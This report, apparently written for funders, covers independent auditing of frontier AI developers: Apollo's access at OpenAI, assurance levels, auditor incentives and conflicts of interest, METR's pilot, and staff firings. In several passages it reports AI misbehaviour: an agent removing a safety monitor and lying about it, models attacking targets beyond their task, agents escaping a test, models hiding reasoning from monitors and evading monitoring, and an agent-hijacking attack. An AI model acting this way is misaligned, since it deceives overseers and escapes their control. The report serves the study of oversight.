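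OpenAI and Apollo disagree about how much training Apollo can examine. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the audit's whole scope as part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could request more. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to say something about that part of the run but could not support a general claim about how OpenAI trains its models. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

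Outsiders can do more on their own to check claims about tests than to check other claims. In July 2026, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints (listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). But it is hard to know whether the tests were strong. METR found that its measurement of the same model's ability on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. OpenAI found that its models voiced this suspicion far more often in one test than in real coding work, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports.

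Results also depend on what counts as subversion. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra often recognised the limits of its task and went beyond them anyway, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. It did this much less often when the researchers told it that anything not listed was off limits. A worried regulator could call these attacks subversion, though a developer could plausibly call them overreach.

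The same definition problem is more serious for internal use, because OpenAI has already disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. If that counts as subversion, the claim is already false. It can be true only if subversion requires something more, such as a settled aim of working against the company. Someone other than OpenAI should set the definition before the checking begins.

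OpenAI has promised Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviours they flagged. A record of alerts is weak evidence that nothing else happened, because METR and Redwood had just found ways for agents to avoid the monitoring. A checker would want to read a random sample of logs that raised no alert and talk to staff who noticed something odd but didn't report it. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

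**Detectability.** In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. It sometimes wrote less when it knew somebody was monitoring it. The UK institute found that reading the chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. In one simulation, a monitor missed many more violations when it saw the full reasoning than when it saw only the actions, perhaps because a plausible explanation made the violations look harmless. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to analyse the full reasoning, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective. A checker therefore needs the raw text and the freedom to choose how to analyse it.

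The other claims depend partly on the claim that OpenAI would notice hostile reasoning in its models. When OpenAI and Apollo published joint tests for scheming in 2025, OpenAI warned that the results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. In Apollo's account, a scheming model escapes detection only if it behaves well while people are watching and reasons in a way they can't interpret. If OpenAI can't show that it would notice hostile reasoning, then tests and logs that show no problems are much weaker evidence, and training records that only the company holds matter more. A funder able to pay for one of the four checks would do well to start with detectability.

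### How much confidence an audit can support

Two auditors can examine the same claim and be justified in having very different levels of confidence in it. The table gives the terms of each AI Assurance Level, with cost estimates that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge are rough.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | A conclusion it could support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, its chain of thought and some internal documents | A three-week test found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment |
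| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Partial view inside key systems, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules for this launch | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full view inside every model, any document or employee, and continuous monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring |
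| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across all computing hardware, and inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they use the company's documents as a guide but draw conclusions from evidence they gather themselves, which lets them catch sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results. An AAL-3 auditor can detect most concealment. AAL-4 is designed for a company actively trying to deceive the auditor.

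Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because it is the most rigorous form of checking that already exists. It is also the cheapest, which matters if every developer is to have it. They set AAL-2 as the next target for developers of the most advanced models, whose mistakes could do more harm, and expected auditors to be able to do it by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy spending on research that had yet to begin.

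Apollo's work at OpenAI falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its four months on site and its access to reinforcement learning transcripts and intermediate checkpoints resemble AAL-2. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo probably can't say much more about how the company behaves as a whole than an AAL-1 auditor could.

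An audit can also be right about what it examined but misleading about the company, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might clear the flagship product while staff use a riskier model internally. One of the two models in the July attack was an unreleased prototype, so even a perfect audit of the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have missed it. Findings can also go out of date, because a developer can give a model a new tool or loosen a filter without changing the model itself. Auditors should therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it if those conditions change.

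An AAL-4 audit would give "treaty-grade" confidence, a phrase that comes from the comparison with arms control, where each government assumes that the other will cheat if it can and has the resources to do it well. An American audit of an American company would have to persuade officials in Beijing who start from that assumption. Auditors would need chips that produce hard-to-forge records of what they have run, several audit teams with no shared dependencies, unannounced inspections and rewards for employees who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues also think governments would probably have to take part, to give the audit legitimacy and enforce it.

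Promises to slow AI development fall in the upper half of this scale. If Anthropic made one, a rival would most want to know whether it had an undisclosed training run. Finding that out takes at least AAL-3. Even then, a government that expected Anthropic to exploit every gap would not rely on the answer when the stakes were very high. Evaluators embedded at a company's invitation are a start, but for now rivals are asked to accept much weaker evidence than they would need.

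### When the state should do the checking

An outside check can come from a government as well as from a paid private auditor. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine systems of safety and financial checks, mostly American, to see when governments do the checking themselves. The cases included aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, company accounts and medical software. The paper drew a three-step method from them.

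The more critical an audit is, the more it needs an independent auditor, either a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. An audit is more critical if the risks are severe or poorly understood, a failure would harm people outside the company, the auditor must see sensitive information, or the company's claims are costly to verify.

The next step is to consider efficiency, meaning which auditor has, or could acquire, the staff, expertise and access to do the work. When an audit is less critical, efficiency can decide who does it, and it often favours private firms. Market structure also matters, because a government can inspect a handful of companies more easily than hundreds.

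Finally, the method matches auditors to each part of the work. Stein and colleagues separate designing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it, because different bodies can do each part. In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in all three. For radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

For advanced AI, the researchers concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in the most critical tests, especially those that look inside a model ("white-box" tests, or "grey-box" if the view is partial). Under official supervision, private firms could audit governance and security and run tests that only send queries to a model. Of the four Apollo claims, the one about training is best suited to public bodies, because the risk is poorly understood, the evidence includes some of OpenAI's most valuable secrets,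 and a mistake could harm people who have never used its products.

Stein and colleagues observed who audits under which conditions in the nine systems, and assumed that a system is good when the auditor suits the conditions. They did not measure whether any of the systems worked well, so their findings are better evidence of what governments tend to do than of what prevents accidents.

The recommendation also goes beyond what governments can do now. The researchers estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for AI audits. The $10 million that ChinaTalk mentioned for CAISI, the American testing centre, would come to $50,000 each for 200 people, with nothing left for computing. CAISI has shown that it can do skilled work on a small scale. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI staff found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which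 operates a computer for its user. They at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack succeeded about half the time.

Brundage and colleagues are warier of depending on the state, because governments may lack the expertise or move too slowly. They prefer a market of private auditors, with a government-approved body to set standards and discipline the auditors. Officials would still decide who oversees the auditors, so the two proposals differ less than they first appear to. A donor can't create a public auditor, but can pay a private group to design tests that a public body could later adopt, which is useful under either proposal.

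### The case against outside checks

Some critics think the new assessments are mostly for show. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI often approves each member of the outside teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The company earns credit for openness while deciding what outsiders see. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

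Apollo has some protection against this. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad, and Apollo may publish a list of the questions it could not assess. Brundage and colleagues would go further and copy financial auditors, who count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. This would let readers recognize a thin audit, but only if they learn what the company refused. In the December dispute, neither Meinke nor Chen publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had turned down, so outsiders can't tell whose account is fairer. A funder could make its grant conditional on publishing a list of refused requests.

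Another objection is that an auditor with a list of claims will miss anything nobody thought to list. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant can identify most of the ways it might fail and estimate how likely each one is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this doesn't work for frontier AI, because its abilities are so general and people use it in such open-ended settings.

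Outsiders can narrow this gap. In the "robustness" assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes, they choose their own methods instead of repeating the developer's. Interviews also help, as Von Arx pointed out, because employees can tell outside auditors what the auditors have overlooked. Timing also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier for harm, and some evaluators want to test models while they are still in training. The objection is still fair, but it applies equally to a developer's own testers, who also work from a list. It is a better argument for funding measures that don't depend on predicting the failure, such as isolating test environments and shutting agents down quickly, than for moving money from auditors to internal test teams.

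Companies worry most about their secrets. Reuters has reported that they fear evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. During the monitoring exercise, METR's and Redwood's researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI-issued laptops and other devices that never left the building.

How well such precautions work depends on the kind of information being protected. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that a person could pass on in a sentence, such as a detail of an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy. But once an evaluator has learned an algorithmic detail, the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement, as it does with employees who leave for a competitor.

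Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods that would let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such a method using secure sections of Nvidia chips, but so far only on small systems that Anthropic does not use in production.

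Outside testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed in August that two external partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Some cybersecurity tests run with lowered safeguards, so a weakness in the test environment matters more than it would with the public version of the model. Keeping outsiders away would not remove the danger, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test that OpenAI was running itself. Whoever runs these tests needs a sealed environment and someone watching it, and a small evaluator may need a grant to afford either.

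## Finding out whom the auditor answers to

An outside check helps only if the auditor would report a bad result. Suppose a foundation pays for an audit of a developer's agent monitoring because insurers and a few governments want to rely on it. The foundation needs an auditor because it can't read the logs itself, so it also can't easily tell whether the auditor read them carefully or left something out. The developer can see most of what the auditor does and has a lot to gain from a favourable report.

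The auditor here answers to the foundation, which acts for everyone who will rely on the report. But the auditor deals every day with the developer, which may be able to reward or punish it.

### Why an auditor might go easy

In *The Auditor as an Economic Agent* (1982), Rick Antle modeled the auditor as having interests of its own. Economists had previously modeled the auditor as an instrument that gave accurate readings at a price. Antle's auditor likes money and dislikes effort, so paying for an audit doesn't guarantee hard work or honesty. A company's owner has to give both the manager and the auditor reasons to work hard and tell the truth.

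Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) explains how an auditor can come to side with the company it audits. In Tirole's model, a supervisor watches an agent on behalf of a principal and sometimes finds evidence that would cost the agent money. The supervisor can hide this evidence but can't fabricate any. The agent will pay the supervisor up to the cost of disclosure to hide it, so the supervisor becomes the agent's advocate and reports only evidence that helps the agent. To prevent this, the principal can pay the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the agent would pay to hide it, or reduce what the agent stands to lose.

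A foundation usually can't outbid a developer for an auditor's loyalty. If a finding would delay a launch worth $50 million a month, the developer could afford favours worth far more than the foundation's whole grant. These favours need not be cash or even be discussed. The auditor may expect that a gentle report will bring another contract or earlier access to the next model. A funder therefore does better to remove the developer's means of granting favours than to try to match them.

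In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée model an owner who can use two auditors. The internal auditor is cheap but may collude with the manager, while the external auditor is expensive and honest. Sending the external auditor occasionally can keep the internal one honest if the penalty for hiding a finding is large enough. In AI, even an outside auditor may depend on the developer, which usually chose it. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could instead take the honest auditor's role and re-examine a sample of the cases that private auditors had cleared.

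### The price of a candid report

The figures in this example are illustrative. An auditor earns $2 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the auditor discounts it at 10% a year, and the contract is worth

2 × (1 − 1.1⁻⁵) / 0.1 ≈ $7.6 million.

In an ordinary year, there is a 5% chance that the developer will drop the auditor. An unfavourable report raises that to 40%. The extra risk costs the auditor

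(0.40 − 0.05) × 7.6 ≈ $2.7 million.

An auditor who cared only about money would report the problem only if the expected cost of hiding it were more than $2.7 million. That cost is q × L, where q is the chance that a hidden finding comes to light and L is what the auditor would then lose in other business, fines and lawsuits. With a 10% chance of exposure, L has to be about $27 million, which few nonprofits or start-ups could pay. If somebody re-checked one audit in five and always caught omissions, an L of about $13 million could be enough.

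Reputation does more to keep a large auditor honest than a small one. An auditor with ten such clients has business worth about $76 million, and if exposure would cost it half of that, a 7% chance of being caught is enough to keep it honest. An auditor with a single client can lose only that client, so the chance would have to be more than one in three. There are very few frontier developers, so an auditor that works only for them can't have many clients. Established testing or accounting firms have an advantage because they have other clients to lose, though they may know less about AI.

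The result depends most on the 40% chance of dismissal after a bad report, which is a guess. If the chance were only 15%, candour would cost the auditor about $760,000. The calculation also treats the whole fee as profit. If the audit costs $1.5 million a year to carry out, the auditor risks only a quarter as much. Because few people can do this work, an auditor that loses a client in late 2026 may quickly find another.

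A funder can change some of these numbers through the contract. If the developer can't cancel for three years, only the fees for the fourth and fifth years are at risk. Those fees are worth about $2.6 million today, and the price of candour falls to about $900,000. Researchers and lawmakers have tried other changes to how auditors are paid, but an auditor can also depend on a developer for things other than money.

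### An evaluator that takes no fee

METR takes no payment from developers, so by this calculation it would lose no income by being candid. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much a developer can still influence an evaluator it doesn't pay.

The report came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and supplied unpublished information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR assessed companies instead of individual models so that it could repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a product launch.

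METR organised the evidence by asking what harm the agents could do, whether they might have a motive to try, and whether the safeguards would let them succeed. The evidence came from its own tests, the companies' information, published documents and a separate exercise, begun by an Anthropic employee, in which a tester attacked the company's defences. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to stop.

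METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its unpublished information METR could use. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

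However, until a company approved the use of its unpublished information, it could leave the pilot for any reason and METR would not tell the public. METR calls this a "silent exit". Each company could also remove or anonymise unpublished information about itself. METR noted these cuts only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective call. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

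METR also admitted that its reliance on good relationships with the companies had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions. A reader commented under the post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

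The most serious of these weaknesses is that a company can withdraw silently. The company with the worst results would have the strongest reason to leave, so those that remain may look safer than the industry. Nothing suggests that a fifth company joined and withdrew, but readers of the report can't rule it out. The report was also written to avoid comparisons, so it gives little help to someone deciding which developer to insure or regulate more strictly.

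On the other hand, METR had no legal power to make anyone take part. If developers had been unable to withdraw, a cautious company lawyer might have kept one out altogether, and the public would have learned nothing about its internal agents. METR's report also did not flatter the developers, since it warned that rogue deployments would become more robust. The pilot is good evidence that an unpaid evaluator can publish an alarming overall finding, but weaker evidence that such an evaluator would single out one company.

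The companies' promise not to require approval of the text also covered only this pilot. A month after the public report appeared, METR again needed OpenAI's approval for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Seven powers to look for

A funder can find out whom an auditor answers to by reading the agreement and writing down who holds each of seven powers. The table covers the case where the developer holds them, as it often does.

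| Power | How a developer could use it | A term that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | Pass over one known for severity | A regulator or funder chooses from a published list |
| Paying | Withhold the next contract | A fixed fee for several years, whatever the auditor finds |
| Granting access | Keep the auditor away from a weak area, or allow too little time | The auditor publishes a list of refused requests |
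| Approving staff | Exclude an expert who knows where to look | The developer must object in writing and on security grounds |
| Redacting | Remove the evidence that makes a finding convincing | Narrow categories of redaction, which the auditor may dispute in public |
| Ending the work | Leave before bad news appears | A public start date and scope, and a public notice if the work ends early |
| Receiving the report | Read it first, or keep it private | The funder or regulator receives the same draft on the same day |

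METR's newer agreement with Anthropic changes some of these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

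SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, has weaker rights. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three evaluator tiers, where evaluators do narrowly scoped work and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review. A funder supporting both nonprofits would be paying for quite different work, even though both are "independent evaluators" of the same company. Anthropic also chose both of them, which experts told Reuters was itself a concern.

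A developer that controls an auditor's access can also limit the auditor's time. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at first had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in all. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. The short visits could affect what the researchers found even if nobody edited their report.

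If a funder can change only one of these terms, it should probably remove the developer's right to end the audit quietly, because a developer with that right can escape all the other conditions. Announcing the audit's start date and scope takes almost no effort and reveals no trade secrets, and people will then know to ask why if no report appears.

### Funders with a stake in the outcome

A funder also has some of these powers. It chooses whom to support, can stop paying, and may own part of the company the auditor is examining. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, describes several of these connections, most of them to Anthropic.

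Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced the organisation's grants, but argued that nothing would prevent such influence. The connections are public, and Karnofsky has acknowledged that many of the organisation's employees are socially close to the AI safety community.

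Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and observes its board meetings. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores AI companies on how well they manage risk. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. According to the article, SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. But it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence against favouritism. Because every rival still scored lower, the cuts can't settle whether a different funder would have led to a different ranking.

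METR and Apollo Research both publish policies on conflicts of interest, so the article's broader claim that AI safety lacks the safeguards common in drug research, such as disclosure rules, is too strong for evaluators. The article is also only partly right that METR deliberately moved away from the dominant sources of money. METR lists among its supporters Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the article says Tallinn backs. The article counts both among the funders whose money converges on the same few organisations. It also describes its total for Coefficient Giving's grants in two incompatible ways, so a funder should check its figures before using them.

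METR, a nonprofit, says in *Why donate?* that it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees," so it would have to turn down $10,000 from an Anthropic engineer. The rule doesn't mention outside investors, so someone with a much larger financial interest in Anthropic could apparently still donate. It also isn't clear whether METR would accept employees' money through a pooled fund whose managers choose the recipients.

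AVERI, the think tank that promotes auditing, has accepted gifts from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is reasonable, since staff who worry about their employer are likely to support outside checks. But employees often own shares in their company and may prefer standards it already meets. AVERI doesn't audit anyone, so these gifts can't soften an audit report, but they could affect the standards that every auditor later uses.

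Apollo Research does charge the companies it evaluates. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price because a healthy evaluation industry should pay its workers properly. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, and any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules deal with bribes and shareholdings, but they can't remove the fear of losing a client in the worked example. METR has less reason to fear losing clients, but it depends more on its donors.

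Dependence on a few donors can be a problem even when none of them has a conflict of interest. Redwood Research recorded about $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. Its tax filing doesn't explain the fall, which may partly reflect bookkeeping, since charities often record a multi-year grant all at once. Still, an organisation with finances like these has good reason not to upset its largest donor.

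The industry may soon supply much more of the money. Anthropic's seven co-founders announced in January 2026 that they would give away 80% of their wealth, but they named no recipients. Critics worry that a company's staff will give to evaluators who help it operate and not to groups that want to stop it. Many separate choices could produce this pattern without any donor intending it. Employees disagree with one another, though, and some give money to their employers' critics. Governments and foundations with no shares in AI companies also fund evaluators, which makes it easier for an evaluator to turn down a gift that would compromise it.

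A funder can judge its conflict of interest by comparing its shareholding in a developer with its grants to the auditor. For example, a funder with $100 million of a developer's shares loses $1 million if a damaging audit lowers their value by 1%. That loss would be twice a $500,000 annual grant to the auditor. Selling the shares would remove the conflict. If the funder can't sell, it can disclose the holding, let somebody else choose the auditor, and commit the money for several years with no right to see drafts. It can also limit how much of the auditor's budget it provides, so that the auditor could survive without the funder.

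Some conflicts come from personal history. People move between developers, evaluators and grantmakers, and too few people are qualified for funders to exclude everyone who has worked in the industry. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives an example from the Hugging Face investigation. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who had publicly called for an investigation, and has since hired him. His public position could make OpenAI doubt his neutrality, just as an auditor's past job at OpenAI could worry everyone else. Disclosing past jobs and public positions lets readers take them into account.

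### Whether staff can talk to auditors

Interviews can fill the gaps in an auditor's documents only if employees feel safe speaking. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

On 1 September, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak within weeks. Security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app, to disappear. Balesni said investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.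 Greenblatt denies being the source. OpenAI fired the three about a week after the phone checks, in separate meetings at the same hour.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that contact with the group was at least part of the complaint. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

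The researchers dispute this, and all three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said the only reason given was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody provided details or put anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, but said he had first removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it.

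Wang's case was different. She said OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly opening an executive's email. Wang said she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September, she said, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so the exact complaint against Wang is unclear.

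Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which of these accounts is right. OpenAI has not identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, and most of what is known about the dismissal meetings comes from the people it dismissed. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a company may have sound legal and ethical reasons for not publishing evidence against former staff. METR declined to comment.

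Staff who believe a colleague lost a job over contact with an auditor may avoid auditors, even if the real reason was something else. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand testimony from someone in a dispute with the company, but the fear is plausible, since security staff had searched phones for messages to a person who had worked on an outside investigation.

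The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. But Apollo's terms in November still required it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list, according to an NPR report carried by WXPR.

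Anthropic has given its staff a clearer instruction to share information with METR except in listed categories, such as model architecture, that carry a high risk of leaking. An employee who follows that rule can point to it in writing if a manager later objects. METR also proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help people who are willing to talk but don't want their manager in the room. A funder can make a written rule like Anthropic's a condition of its grant. It can also ask the auditor how many employees approached it, and how many of those conversations the developer knew about.

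## Funding a developer's own safety work

A developer's safety staff usually have access that an outside auditor has to negotiate for. They can work with the newest models during training and inspect the training data without trade secrets leaving the company. They can also often fix a flaw in a monitor the day they find it, whereas an auditor would write a report.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack included steps that METR could have recommended but only a developer could take. By mid-August it had paused some of its frontier training and introduced new monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

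Good safeguards built by one developer can also spread to others. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky argues that a frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt and test policies that regulators could later require. A nonprofit can also design a monitor for AI agents, but a company that has run one on its own agents can tell its rivals how much it costs and how often it raises false alarms.

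Safety teams often run short of computing power before they run short of money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that splits its chips between paying customers, research into stronger models and safety research, which starts with 5%. In a scenario where keeping this split leads to catastrophe 75% of the time, moving chips from customers to safety, most heavily in the early months, lowers the risk to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%.

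Gan assumed these risk levels rather than measuring them, so the percentages are weak evidence of the real danger. The advice on timing is more useful. Knowledge gained early reduces the risk at every later stage, so funders should lean towards funding a developer's safety research early, unless that research is about to become much more productive.

Few donors could pay for a shift of that size. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing, one percentage point of that is $100 million, more than donors pledged to METR in six months. A company with that budget also seems a poor candidate for charity. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the nonprofit that owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion, plans to give away at least $1 billion this year.

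This objection is hard to answer for general support. It is weaker against narrower grants, because a company's wealth doesn't automatically reach its safety team. The OpenAI Foundation paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024. A donor can pay for work that managers have turned down, or attach a condition they would not otherwise accept.

### Ways to put the money in

A developer can spend a general grant on anything. That suits a small nonprofit, but a rich company can cut its own safety spending by nearly the amount of the grant.

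**Named projects.** A project grant pays a team for a specific piece of work, and the funder can ask to see the result.

Some critics worry that safety research speeds up AI development, and Gan accepts that legitimate safety research can. Much of it also improves the developer's product. A funder can choose work that would earn the developer little even if it succeeded, such as sealing off test environments or trying to defeat the developer's own monitors. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a developer that trusts its monitors may let its AI agents do more.

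A fellowship pays a researcher to work at the developer for a fixed time, perhaps a year. A secondment lends the developer an employee of a university or evaluator, who returns afterwards. The funding is tied to the researcher, who can bring back whatever knowledge the confidentiality agreement allows. The risk is that the developer hires the researcher permanently. An evaluator that already struggles to recruit could lose its best researcher through a secondment that a donor paid for.

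Computing credits help when a team has good researchers and too few chips. They have to reach the team directly, on top of its normal quota, or managers can cut the quota by the same amount. A cloud provider can often tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. Someone would need to read the project logs to tell them apart.

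In return for capital, an investor can ask for governance rights such as a board seat, a veto or access to information. Owning shares also gives the investor a reason to want good news about the company, as it does for funders who own parts of the companies their grantees audit. Governance rights can remain in force after goodwill fades. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tyler Whitmer explains that OpenAI's nonprofit has direct power over safety decisions through a Safety and Security Committee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured regular meetings and 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their monitoring.

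A later investor may gain rights that conflict with a developer's earlier commitments. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #16* that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed to keep it. As a deal with Microsoft was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. According to Amodei, Altman at first denied that the provision existed. Altman says he does not remember the exchange.

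Large companies commonly have an internal audit team that checks whether managers' controls work and reports to the board instead of the chief executive. AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued in 2023 that frontier developers need one too. It could find ineffective risk controls, give directors a more accurate view of the risks and receive complaints from staff who fear their managers. At OpenAI, an internal audit team might have found before July that alerts about escaping agents did not reach the researchers running the test.

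Schuett also lists the weaknesses. Internal audit slows things down, senior managers can capture it, and its quality depends on the people who do it. The six companies that signed the September accord have already promised a team to check their controls, so a funder should not pay for that team's basic staffing. It could pay for training, shared methods or a review of the team's independence. The board committee should set the team's budget, hire its head and have sole power to dismiss them. An outside auditor can re-examine some of the team's work, much as the external auditor keeps the internal one honest in Kofman and Lawarrée's model.

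### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

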